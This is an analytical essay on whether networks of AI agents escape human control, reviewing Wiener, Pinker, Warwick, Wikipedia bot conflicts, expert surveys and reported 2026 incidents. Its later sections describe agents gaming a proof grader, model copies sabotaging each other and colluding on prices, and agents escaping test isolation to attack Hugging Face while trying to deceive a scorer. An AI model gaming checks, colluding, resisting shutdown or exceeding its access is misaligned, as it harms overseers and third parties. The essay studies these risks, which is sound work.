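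In a feedback loop, a machine's action affects other machines, whose responses make it act again. Suppose two booksellers use programs to price the same book. One program charges 25% more than the rival shop, and the other charges 1% less. Each round of changes multiplies the price by 1.25 × 0.99, or about 1.24. After 20 rounds, a £20 book costs more than £1,400. Either rule is sensible for a shop whose competitors are people with fixed prices. As with copying, the threshold is 1, and the price grows only if the multiplier is above it. If the first program had charged only 1% more, each round would have multiplied the price by 0.9999, and it would hardly have moved.

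### What evidence the 2025 taxonomy had

Hammond and colleagues put these mechanisms into a wider classification. They describe three ways a group of agents can fail: those with the same goal may fail to coordinate, those with different goals may come into conflict, and those that ought to compete may collude. They also list seven risk factors for these failures, including network effects, selection pressures and emergent agency. The evidence for these three risk factors varies a good deal.

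*Network effects* are changes in a group's behaviour that come from how its members are connected. Hammond and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, and after each rewrite tested how many factual questions the model could still answer from the text. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. This is a real danger for chains of agents, but weak evidence of emergence, because the same model did all the rewriting. Losing about 6% of the remaining correct answers with each rewrite is enough to explain the fall, and one agent revising its own work eight times might do as badly.

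They had better evidence on copying. In one simulation they cite, a single doctored image compromised a network of up to a million agents, and the number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubles at each step, reaching a million takes about 20 steps. Other experiments spread false knowledge or malicious instructions in a similar way. In all of these, the researchers designed the harmful content to spread, so the experiments show that it can spread through a network, but not that this would start without an attacker.

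For *selection pressures*, their main example is an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents repeatedly played a game where selfishness benefited the individual but generosity benefited the group. Later generations could inherit successful strategies. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. Those on OpenAI's GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and those on Google's Gemini often fell below 60%. The rules of inheritance were the same for all three, so the difference came from the models. Selection matters, but a designer cannot predict its effect from the network's rules alone.

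*Emergent agency* means that a group has goals or abilities that its members lack, as a termite colony builds a mound that no single termite could. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation programs that each only filter unpopular posts but together shift the political views of a site's users. They called this part of their work speculative. As of February 2025, before the agent swarms of 2026, they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, or of any collective agency that posed an obvious risk. The closest case they mentioned was a swarm of simple building robots.

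### The bots that edited Wikipedia

Yasseri based his warnings on research that he and others had done on Wikipedia's *bots*, programs that make routine edits. In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) identified 1,549 bots in 13 language editions and counted how often they *reverted* one another, undoing an edit by restoring the previous version of the article. Between 2001 and 2010, bots on the English Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, compared with 3 times for people reverting people. The years-long fights that Yasseri described were slow, typically with a month between reverts.

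The comparison with people is less striking than it looks, because bots make far more edits. On the English Wikipedia, about 0.2% of bots' edits reverted another bot, while nearly 8% of people's edits reverted another person. Yasseri later concluded that only differences between human operators could explain why German bots were efficient while Portuguese bots kept reverting each other. But Tsvetkova and colleagues had already reported that this difference between the bots disappeared once they allowed for how much more the Portuguese bots edited.

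Geiger and Halfaker (2017), two researchers with long experience of Wikipedia, then examined 561,936 cases of one bot reverting another, in seven languages and over a longer period. In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, they found that 93.9% of these reverts drew no revert in return on the same article. About 96% involved tidying links after someone had renamed an article or moved information.

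For example, people disagreed about whether the dash in "Japan–United States relations" should have spaces around it. Each time someone changed the title, a bot updated the pages that redirected readers to the article. When an editor changed the title back, a second bot updated those pages again, which restored their earlier version and so counted as a revert. Both bots ran the same code and did what their operators wanted.

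Tsvetkova and colleagues counted exchanges between each pair of bots across all articles, so two bots that tidied links throughout Wikipedia could appear to be in a long fight. Geiger and Halfaker estimated that only about 0.5% of the reverts, and at most 4%, were real conflicts. Both had worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia and may have been sympathetic to Wikipedia's rules for bots as a result, but they published their data and code for others to check. Tsvetkova and colleagues had also acknowledged that disagreements were a small part of what bots did and had probably ended in 2013, when Wikipedia changed how it stored links between languages.

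Some of the fights were real. One bot, FrescoBot, shortened links that contained the same name twice. Another, Mathbot, updated lists of mathematical topics every day and always wrote the links in the longer form. They undid each other's work 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012, until someone noticed. Each bot worked as designed, and the back-and-forth happened only because both were running, so this is a true case of emergent behaviour. It was also harmless, and anyone who had compared the two bots' instructions could have predicted it.

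Wikipedia's volunteers had already noticed and resolved every bot conflict that Geiger and Halfaker could find. So although the bots are good evidence that machines built with good intentions can work against each other, they provide little evidence that designers lose control when this happens.

### When interaction makes a group safer

Many of the apparent fights between bots on Wikipedia were a form of cooperation. When an administrator locks an article, one bot adds a notice, and when the lock expires, another bot removes the notice. In 2016 a bug made CyberBot II delete references that it was supposed to repair, and AnomieBOT kept restoring them. The two bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages before CyberBot II's operator fixed the bug. Without AnomieBOT the references would have stayed deleted, even though a count of reverts would make the exchange look like a fight.

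Errors can also cancel out. If three agents each answer a question correctly 90% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. With 11 agents, this rises to 99.97%. But if the agents are copies of one model and fail on the same questions, the majority is right only 90% of the time, however many vote. Letting agents see one another's answers before voting may have a similar effect, because those that copy the first answer no longer provide independent evidence.

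Checking can stop a bad behaviour from spreading. If R is 1.5 and a second agent intercepts half of the attempts to pass on a harmful trick, R falls to 0.75 and the trick dies out. The check need not be perfect, but it has to work on the agents that are passing the trick on. Wu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which groups coped better with faulty members when agents could challenge one another's work or an inspector reviewed their messages. They also cite evidence that defences against the spread of malicious instructions can make agents worse at working together. Designers may therefore have to give up some useful cooperation to keep R below 1.

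### How to tell whether the network was the cause

Suppose each of 1,000 connected agents cheated only once in 1,000 earlier tests, but 100 of them cheat on a new task. The number of agents alone cannot explain this, because 1,000 independent agents cheating at that rate would produce about one cheat. A common cause could still explain it, such as a loophole in the new task that the earlier tests did not contain.

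To find out, the designers can give the same task to 1,000 copies of the agents that cannot communicate with each other. If about 100 of them cheat as well, the network did not cause the cheating. If only one does, the connections probably caused the difference. The isolated agents need the same tools and working time as the connected ones, because an agent that spends longer on a problem may find the loophole without help.

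The designers should repeat both versions several times, because one early cheat may have led to all the others in a run, so a thousand connected agents don't count as a thousand independent trials. They should also change the connections while leaving the agents and the task alone, for instance by delaying messages or limiting how many agents can read each one. If cheating falls sharply when messages reach fewer agents, copying is a plausible explanation. Replacing the useful messages with irrelevant ones of the same length would show whether the content mattered.

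Even then, the agents are part of the explanation, because a trick spreads only if the network delivers it and the agents accept it. Saying that the network caused an outcome means that the same agents, with the same task, would not have produced it if they had been connected differently or not at all. By this standard, Vaid's experiments show that the network increased cheating, but not that it created a new kind of behaviour, because some agents also cheated alone.

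After a real incident, investigators usually cannot run the whole system again. Wu and colleagues consider agents that had all gathered on the same unauthorised message board. They might have told one another where it was, or they might have received the same information with their tasks, found the board independently or read about it on the public web. Logs can help if they record what each agent read and when. An agent that used the board before receiving any message about it must have learned of it some other way.

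## Whether outperforming people means escaping their control

Once investigators know that a network caused an unwanted outcome, its designers can usually change the connections, limit the messages or switch the machines off. The argument's fifth premise is that people lose this ability when machines outperform them.

In 1960 Wiener distinguished machines that outperform people in intelligence from machines that do so only "in the performance of tasks", which he thought were already common.

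Doing a task better than people does not by itself free a machine from their control. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster than any mathematician, but it does nothing more until someone presses another key. A chess program on a phone can beat the world champion, but anyone holding the phone can turn it off. A machine can escape control by acting too fast for people to intervene, even if it does its job badly. A badly written trading program, for example, might trade worse than a beginner and lose a fortune before anyone stops it.

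Greater intelligence is harder to define. Wiener thought of it as a series of levels. A program that plays by a fixed rule is at the lowest level, and one that learns from past games, like Samuel's, is at the next. A player at a higher level judges how much of the past is still worth studying. Wiener credited the brain's superiority at the higher levels to its ability to modify itself, but he saw no particular level that machines could never reach.

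The intelligence that matters most for control is skill at gaining or resisting control. A machine with this skill could predict what its supervisors will do, find weaknesses in their safeguards or persuade them to leave it running. A calculator outperforms people at arithmetic but has none of these abilities, so the fifth premise is plausible only for machines that outperform people at much more than their assigned task.

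### The clever slave

Wiener compared machines to slaves to argue that intelligence and obedience conflict. He imagined a Greek philosopher who belonged to a less intelligent Roman, and thought such a slave must often have dominated his master. He concluded that the rule of machines Butler had foreseen came nearer as machines became more efficient and operated at a higher psychological level.

An enslaved philosopher might dominate his master because he has wishes of his own and is clever enough to get his way. The part about wishes does not apply easily to machines, because a machine's goals come from how people build and train it, while the philosopher had his wishes before anyone enslaved him. Samuel denied that machines had any will at all.

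But the slave might also dominate a master he wants to serve. If the Roman cannot read the Greek contracts he signs, he can only decide whether to trust his slave, and he will not notice an honest mistake. An investor who follows a program's advice without understanding it is in the same position, even if the program has no will. But the investor can ask a second adviser, test the program on questions whose answers he knows, or learn more about investing.

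Wiener's claim was also about *complete* subservience, which designers may not need. They mainly need a machine to stop when told and to stay within its limits. A surgeon can be far more skilled than her hospital's managers and refuse an improper order, yet still stay out of the operating theatre when they suspend her. Wiener's comparison gives a reason to worry that an intelligent machine might not obey even in this limited way, but it does not show that intelligence rules out such obedience.

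### Warwick's argument from survival

In *March of the Machines*, Kevin Warwick tried to explain how machines with no initial intention of resisting people might come to do so. He argued that businesses have an economic incentive to automate, and that arms races push armies to give their robots more and more autonomy. In his account, some machines will modify themselves, and those that change toward a "will to survive" are more likely to resist being turned off, so they last longer than the others. Warwick thought this made a takeover by machines almost inevitable.

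His argument relies on selection, so it does not require anyone to want a rebellious machine. Suppose one machine in 1,000 has acquired a change that makes it harder to switch off. Every month the owners try to switch off a random 10% of all machines, but they fail half the time with the resistant ones. They replace the lost machines with copies of those still running. Each month 90% of ordinary machines and 95% of resistant ones survive, so the ratio of resistant to ordinary machines grows by about 5.6%. After about ten and a half years, half of the machines would be resistant.

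This works only if the copies inherit the resistance and the owners do nothing about it. If the owners replaced lost machines with copies of a tested original, the resistance would not spread. They might also notice that a machine has failed to switch off and treat that as a fault. But some customers might pay for resistance. A shop would prefer a delivery robot that thieves cannot switch off, and an army would prefer a drone that the enemy cannot switch off. The economic pressure and arms races that Warwick describes matter because they could lead people to select for resistance when they should be removing it.

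Critics of Warwick's book thought he had exaggerated. John Durant, who reviewed it for the New Statesman, objected that "we use the machines; they don't use us". He also complained that Warwick wrote about machines as if they were people, for example when he suggested that the chess computer Deep Blue had let Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match. V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva replied in the journal Human Physiology that if some machines rebelled, people could use other machines against them. This plan is reasonable if the other machines are different enough, but machines that run the same model may have the same fault.

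In its description of the book, the publisher promised robots with the brain power of cats within five years. That forecast failed, which is a good reason to distrust the book's timetable, but it does not refute the argument from selection, because selection could work slowly.

### Laziness

Wiener put much of the blame on people. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview published by U.S. News & World Report in February 1964, shortly before his death, he agreed that computers might get the upper hand, but said the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". He said that people who worship gadgets want to leave decisions to the machine because they are unwilling to make them. If people ended up less smart than their machines, he said, it would be "suicide" rather than assassination by the machine.

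People can give a machine control out of laziness, even if it could never have taken that control itself. A loan officer who has approved 500 sound recommendations from a program may approve the 501st without reading it. This can happen even if the program is no more intelligent than the officer and doesn't resist anything. When the interviewer asked whether machines could declare war, Wiener said that they could if people let them, and that people would have to create a setup for it. He wanted machines to work out the consequences of pushing the nuclear button in different circumstances, and especially to tell people when *not* to push it.

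Wiener also told the story of the checkers program differently in this interview. The program had beaten its inventor systematically "until he learned a little more about checkers". People can sometimes regain the lead by learning, and Wiener said that if machines ever learned more than people, it would be because people had stopped learning. This was too optimistic, at least for games. Professional Go players were still studying when AlphaGo beat them, and today's chess champions could not catch up with a program on a phone by studying harder.

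The interview and the 1960 article lead to different advice. If laziness is the problem, careful people can stay in control of very capable machines, but if intelligence and subservience conflict, care will eventually not be enough. The two dangers can also reinforce each other, because people have less reason to check a machine that is usually right and find it harder to check one that knows more than they do.

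### Pinker's reply

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay on Wiener's legacy, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people who fear domination by machines confuse intelligence with motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means of reaching a goal, and writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". People often want to dominate their rivals because their intelligence evolved by natural selection, which is competitive. Engineers need not build that desire into an intelligent machine.

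Pinker adds that even a machine that did want power would need people to build its processors, supply its electricity and connect it to motors and factories. One can imagine a malevolent computer that controls everything and cannot be switched off, but he advises simply not building one.

Pinker also rejects Wiener's fear of machines that take their instructions too literally, like the talisman in *The Monkey's Paw*. People who share this fear, he argues, must imagine designers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. They must also imagine a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what people meant. He thinks the ability to choose an action that best satisfies conflicting goals is part of intelligence, so engineers could not forget to include it.

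Parts of Pinker's essay are out of date. He wrote that AI systems handled only problems that needed no stepwise or abstract reasoning, but a model can now prove one of Erdős's conjectures. He also observed that no program had tried to take over its lab, but he wrote that before OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment in 2026. His distinction between intelligence and motivation does not depend on either claim.

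The main weakness in his reply is that a machine can come into conflict with people without wanting to dominate anyone. An agent with a job has a reason to prevent interruptions, because it cannot finish if someone stops it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which this kind of conflict broke out between agents. Anthropic assigned three copies of the same model to translate one program, each into a different programming language. At first, none had any information about the others.

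In four-hour runs, the copies of every model tested soon began to treat the others as deliberate saboteurs and to sabotage them in return. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as the work of another copy. The copies had incompatible instructions and enough access to the computer to do damage, but none had a goal of ruling the others.

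The results also give Pinker some support. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. In many of the truces, the copies apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to intervene. This would be expected if reconciling conflicting goals were part of intelligence. But the most capable models often locked the other copies out before making peace, and Anthropic concluded that models that are better at carrying out a task are not reliably better at cooperating.

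Even a peaceful settlement could bypass the people in charge. In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to a contest to see which programming language gave the fastest program. The copy working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. The three users' instructions conflicted, so at least two users were bound to be disappointed, but the agents chose which two.

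This is indirect evidence about whether agents can escape people's control, because the agents were fighting other agents rather than a person trying to switch them off. Anthropic also set up the conflict on purpose. In a real company, a manager might notice within minutes that three agents had received contradictory orders.

### Where the burden of proof lies

Defenders of the fifth premise have to show that a machine that outperforms people at something is also likely to have a goal that conflicts with human control, and that it could defeat the people and safeguards trying to stop it. The experiment with the three copies bears on how likely such a conflict is, but it provides little evidence that the copies could have beaten Anthropic, which could have ended any run by turning off the computers.

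Pinker and others argue that people choose what to build. Their argument works only if people are likely to refuse to build or connect a dangerous machine, not merely able to refuse. Pinker is confident that gifted designers would test a machine before giving it much power, but DeepMind's researchers were also gifted, and their grader still had a flaw.

Competition makes it harder for a company to refuse to build a machine. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, explain that a developer who slows down to make its systems safer bears the whole competitive disadvantage, while the rest of society gets most of the benefit. If ten companies can build a certain machine and nine refuse, the tenth may still build it. The advice not to build one therefore applies to governments as well as engineers. Pinker argues, however, that people underestimate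 how well laws, norms and institutions restrain technology. He points out that rich democracies have long been able to put surveillance cameras in every bedroom and have not done so. But bedroom cameras would give most people nothing they want, whereas a company that gives an agent access to its servers expects to make money from it.

### Whether groups of agents outperform single ones

A network of agents might outperform people even if none of its members does. How much ability agents gain from being connected depends on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*) compared a single agent with four kinds of group, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

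In an *independent* group, the agents work separately and a program combines their answers without comparing them. In a *centralised* group, a coordinating agent assigns the work and checks it. In a *decentralised* group, the agents debate until they agree. In a *hybrid* group, there is a coordinator, but the agents can also message each other directly.

Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, design and type of task. They gave every design the same tools and total number of steps, so each agent in a group had fewer steps than an agent working alone. The table shows the change in average success compared with the single agent.

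| Type of task | Best result for a group | Worst result for a group |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Research on the web | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Running a computer by typed commands | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Repairing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

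Groups did well at financial analysis because agents could investigate several things at once, such as news reports and a company's official filings. A single agent had to run its searches one at a time and ran short of steps. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the supplies and a third to make the wall. The recipe was available immediately and every agent could already see the supplies, so the first two agents only used up steps and messages.

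Kim and colleagues also found that groups of agents tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. When an agent is already good at a task, a group can add less and still has to spend effort on coordination. If this pattern holds, groups will become less useful for tasks that better models have mastered, but they could still help with tasks at the edge of what those models can do.

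They report that independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised groups only 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' records, of how much extra work came from failures of coordination, not of how many more wrong answers the groups gave. The share of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. The independent agents never exchanged messages, so errors could not have spread between them. Their mistakes went into the final answer because nobody checked them.

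Kim and colleagues also tested a statistical model that predicted a group's success from measurements of the group. On data held back for testing, the model explained only about 37% of the variation in success, but it identified the best design in 87% of cases. A designer could therefore often choose the right kind of group without being able to predict accurately how well it would do.

Every design had the same budget, so these results do not show what happens when an owner adds agents and pays for the extra work. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied this for web applications. The amount of text each agent had to process fell as the group grew to around eight agents, then rose. This measures workload rather than quality, but it suggests that a swarm of hundreds does not automatically benefit from its size.

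### Swarms and peers

Large swarms can be very productive when the work divides easily. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 pieces of open-source software. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic had other agents work alone on assigned parts of the same software.

Running on a model called Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21. The swarm processed about four times as many *tokens*, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, but it also found more flaws per million tokens, about 10 compared with about 3. However, roughly half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the core code, and Anthropic had confined the separate agents to that code. Within the core code, the two methods seemed about equally efficient.

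So the swarm's main advantage may have been its freedom to choose where to look. Some of its agents also built tools and specialised in certain kinds of flaw, which could be a gain from working together. But the swarm found only 12 of the 21 flaws the separate agents found, so it did not make them redundant. To measure the value of the forum, Anthropic would have to give separate agents the same freedom and budget.

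The agents did much worse when they had to rely on one another's work. Anthropic asked swarms of up to 80 agents to build a fantasy game together over 12 hours. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of conflicting changes, most of which never became part of the game. Agents on two newer models avoided the conflicts by mostly keeping to their own files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

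A group can even do worse than one of its members would alone. In another test, Anthropic gave some facts to all four agents in a group and each of the other facts to only one agent. The shared facts pointed to the wrong one of two options, and the private facts pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance. The agents either failed to mention what only they knew or gave in to the apparent consensus.

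Agents running on the same model also tend to have the same ideas. When 30 of them started work on a game at once, 18 gave their version of the code the same name. In a test with a shared queue for computing jobs, every agent tried to get ahead by submitting requests many times a second, a strategy that made sense only if the others did not use it too. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

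In an experiment by Anthropic, between three and eight agents competed to sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they could send private messages, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings, so a regulator who looked only for secret messages would have found none. As sellers, they outperformed agents that compete honestly, at the customers' expense.

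These experiments suggest that newer models are better at working together, but they do not support a general rule that networks are more capable than their members. Anthropic tested only its own models, usually with identical copies in each group. Agents from different companies, with different instructions and histories, might reason less alike but also have more trouble agreeing.

### What 272 experts expected

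Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI risk experts from 37 countries how likely various kinds of harm were by 2030. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert estimated the harm only from those they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies carried on as before, and then assuming that these took practical, cost-effective precautions.

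The experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information. Multi-agent risks, which included conflict, collusion and cascading failures between AI systems, were not in the top five. They were also not among the five risks that still had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if people took precautions. The experts gave every risk at least a 5% chance even with precautions, so they put multi-agent risks between 5% and 10%.

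The category closest to "loss of control" was AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, for which the average estimate was about 17% without new precautions and 9% with them. These are not estimates of the chance that people will lose control of AI, because a misaligned trading system that lost investors $150 billion would count as a catastrophe even if its owners switched it off the same afternoon.

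The categories may also have made multi-agent risks look less important than the experts thought. One expert called these risks a "catalyst" for others, and thought that controls on individual systems and better ways of understanding them would help. Another worried less about the first machine to match human intelligence than about many such machines working together faster than people could oversee them. A third expected society to depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that nobody could simply turn them off. This third scenario is closer to Wiener's warning about laziness than to his comparison with slavery, because people would give up control by coming to rely on the machines.

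The study's press release, GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), includes the researchers' warning not to combine the separate probabilities. The risk categories overlap, and a single AI-assisted attack could belong to several of them. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe without new precautions. It would be badly misleading to treat these risks as independent and conclude that there is at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030.

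There are also reasons to be cautious about the individual numbers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts on a risk often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a good forecasting record. People who worry about AI may also be more willing to answer a long survey about its dangers, and only 20% of the experts invited directly or through colleagues took part. The experts' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had read one another's answers before giving their final ones.

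The estimates are still useful as a record of what informed people feared, and the experts' written reasons are often more informative than their percentages. But the experts had no record of catastrophes caused by networks of AI agents from which to calculate a probability. They also finished answering in November 2025, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

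## Evidence from networks of software agents

In 2026, researchers obtained detailed records of groups of AI agents doing things nobody had asked them to do. Some of the records came from experiments, and others came from routine tests that went wrong. Researchers can use them to examine whether the connections between the agents caused the outcome, and whether the designers could have foreseen it or stopped it in time.

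### The DeepMind provers

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, published on 3 September 2026 by Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at DeepMind, describes 100 agents that worked on mathematics problems. The researchers wanted to see how a large group would collaborate, and The Next Web reports that they had not set out to test whether it would cheat. According to tbreak, all the agents ran on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and received the same core instructions. They differed only in their personas, which gave each agent a random field of mathematics. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, to which the system automatically added every proof the grader accepted. The 71 problems ranged from easy exercises to open conjectures. Once an agent's proof passed, no other agent could get credit for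 that problem.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents honestly solved 37 problems. Then a stuck agent found a gap in the grader. The grader compared the text of each statement with the original, looked for a few forbidden commands and checked that the proof ran, but it did not check that the symbols still had their usual meaning. The agent redefined symbols so that the text of an unproved conjecture expressed something trivially true, then proved that. Other agents, browsing the library for useful techniques, found the fake proofs and learned to write their own.

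Nine of the 100 agents used the trick and dismissed the ban on cheating. Another five refused at first and then gave in. One of these saw that fake proofs were passing and wrote that the threat to reject them "now appears to be a bluff". Others gave up on honest work because cheating agents kept closing problems before they could finish. Twenty-four agents objected. One audited the library, told three others that the proofs contained no mathematics, and announced a boycott. Another confirmed on its own machine that the trick worked, refused to use it, posted a public warning and quit. The remaining 62 never noticed and were still working on real proofs when the problems ran out.

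DeepMind had forbidden cheating, so it must have foreseen it in general, but it did not foresee this flaw, that the trick would spread through the library, or that a quarter of the group would object. The cheating ended only because no problems were left. The objectors had no way to remove a fake proof, dispute it or penalise the agent that submitted it.

The trick reached only 14% of the agents, but it used up every remaining problem because one agent could submit fake proofs of many problems, and each submission closed a problem to everyone else. The pace rose only modestly, from one problem solved about every 92 seconds before the trick appeared to one "solved" about every 48 seconds afterwards, so an alarm that reacted only to speed might have missed it. A rule that paused the run whenever an agent claimed to have settled an open conjecture would have had a better chance of catching the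 trick.

Paglieri and colleagues conclude that designers should give agents open channels that people can audit, and should monitor those channels. Clark (2026) quotes their reasons in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. Repairing the grader is not enough, they argue, because it would leave designers in an endless race against fast and persistent agents. They add that agents without a channel may build a hidden one, and that the board and library that spread the trick also let other agents see it and protest. They also want agents to have ways to settle disputes and impose penalties that increase with each offence. Their proposals draw on Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage shared resources such as pastures and fisheries.

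This is a good argument for monitoring but a weaker one for the library as DeepMind built it. The Next Web's claim that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating holds only for the first agent, which found the flaw alone. Others learned the trick from the library, and in Vaid's experiments agents cheated far less when they worked alone. DeepMind could also have kept the board open while admitting proofs to the library only after a stricter check.

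The division into cheats, converts and objectors recurred in independent runs, so it was probably not due to chance. But the contest was artificial, its grader was weak, and every agent ran on the same model. The percentages may be quite different for other models, or in work where agents do not compete for credit.

### The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a security test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation and gave some of them budgets large enough to run for days.

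In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what happened next. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI had not intended for its products. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

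Agents in the test had to attack programs through a specified flaw, but about 30% to 40% of the programs could not be attacked that way. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with one of these impossible tasks got past its restrictions and left a request for help in a software store that other agents could reach. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

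Within hours the agents had worked out the secret codes, and they could have passed the test by submitting them. But they had read a research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would examine the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the code in the wrong way. OpenAI was using no such scorer, so the agents spent days trying to deceive a check that did not exist. Qubit's *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* ("The judge who wasn't even there", 2026), a Hungarian account of the affair, takes its title from this mistake.

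One agent with a large budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and began to assign work, although nobody at OpenAI had appointed it. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could claim a job, ask the others to hold off, or veto a plan. When the owner of one job stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and only then replaced the missing file. Another agent announced a riskier plan and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, too little time for anyone to answer. After several mix-ups over who had written what, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically.

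Some experiments could inform the whole group but would probably ruin the task of the agent that ran them. The main coordinator had other agents recruit volunteers for these, usually ones with little budget left. One volunteer hesitated until another agent argued that its result would save hundreds. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached several results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For example, the group learned something about how scoring started, which normally happened only after an agent had stopped running. Nobody tested this judgement by giving a single agent the same total budget.

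The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as part of the same search, hoping to find records on its servers that showed how the scorer worked. On 11 July, after one agent found a way in and another confirmed it, the share of the board's active agents taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Wijk and colleagues put the total at roughly 700, and Qubit gives 688. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, but joined because it might help their peers.

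OpenAI had already had several warnings. Qubit reports that agents had been leaving one another messages in the shared store since early May. On 27 June a security system flagged unusual activity, and the engineers on duty traced it to the tests but let them continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic caused an outage. OpenAI paused some tests, replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the old messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. Within about 20 hours, agents were exchanging messages again. OpenAI could therefore have expected the messages, but hardly the imaginary scorer or the resulting attack on another company.

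At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended the agents' runs, but could not identify it. The shutdown was probably not a response to the attack, since IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that OpenAI detected unusual activity and connected it to the attack only on 19 July. The attack had already died down when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

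The agents' speed explains only part of this delay. A person spending ten seconds on each of the roughly 63,000 text messages would need 175 hours to read them, longer than the agents took to write them. But OpenAI had several days to find the board, and could have seen that something was wrong without reading every message, because the board should not have existed.

In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. The events of July partly support his warning, because the agents broke into a real company that was defending itself. But the agents never discovered that their scorer was imaginary, and the attack faded soon after its coordinators stopped, so a swarm would need to be much more capable to do what he describes.

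Wijk and colleagues took no payment and had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI provided the data. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards had worked and how OpenAI had handled the incident. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the cases they point out.

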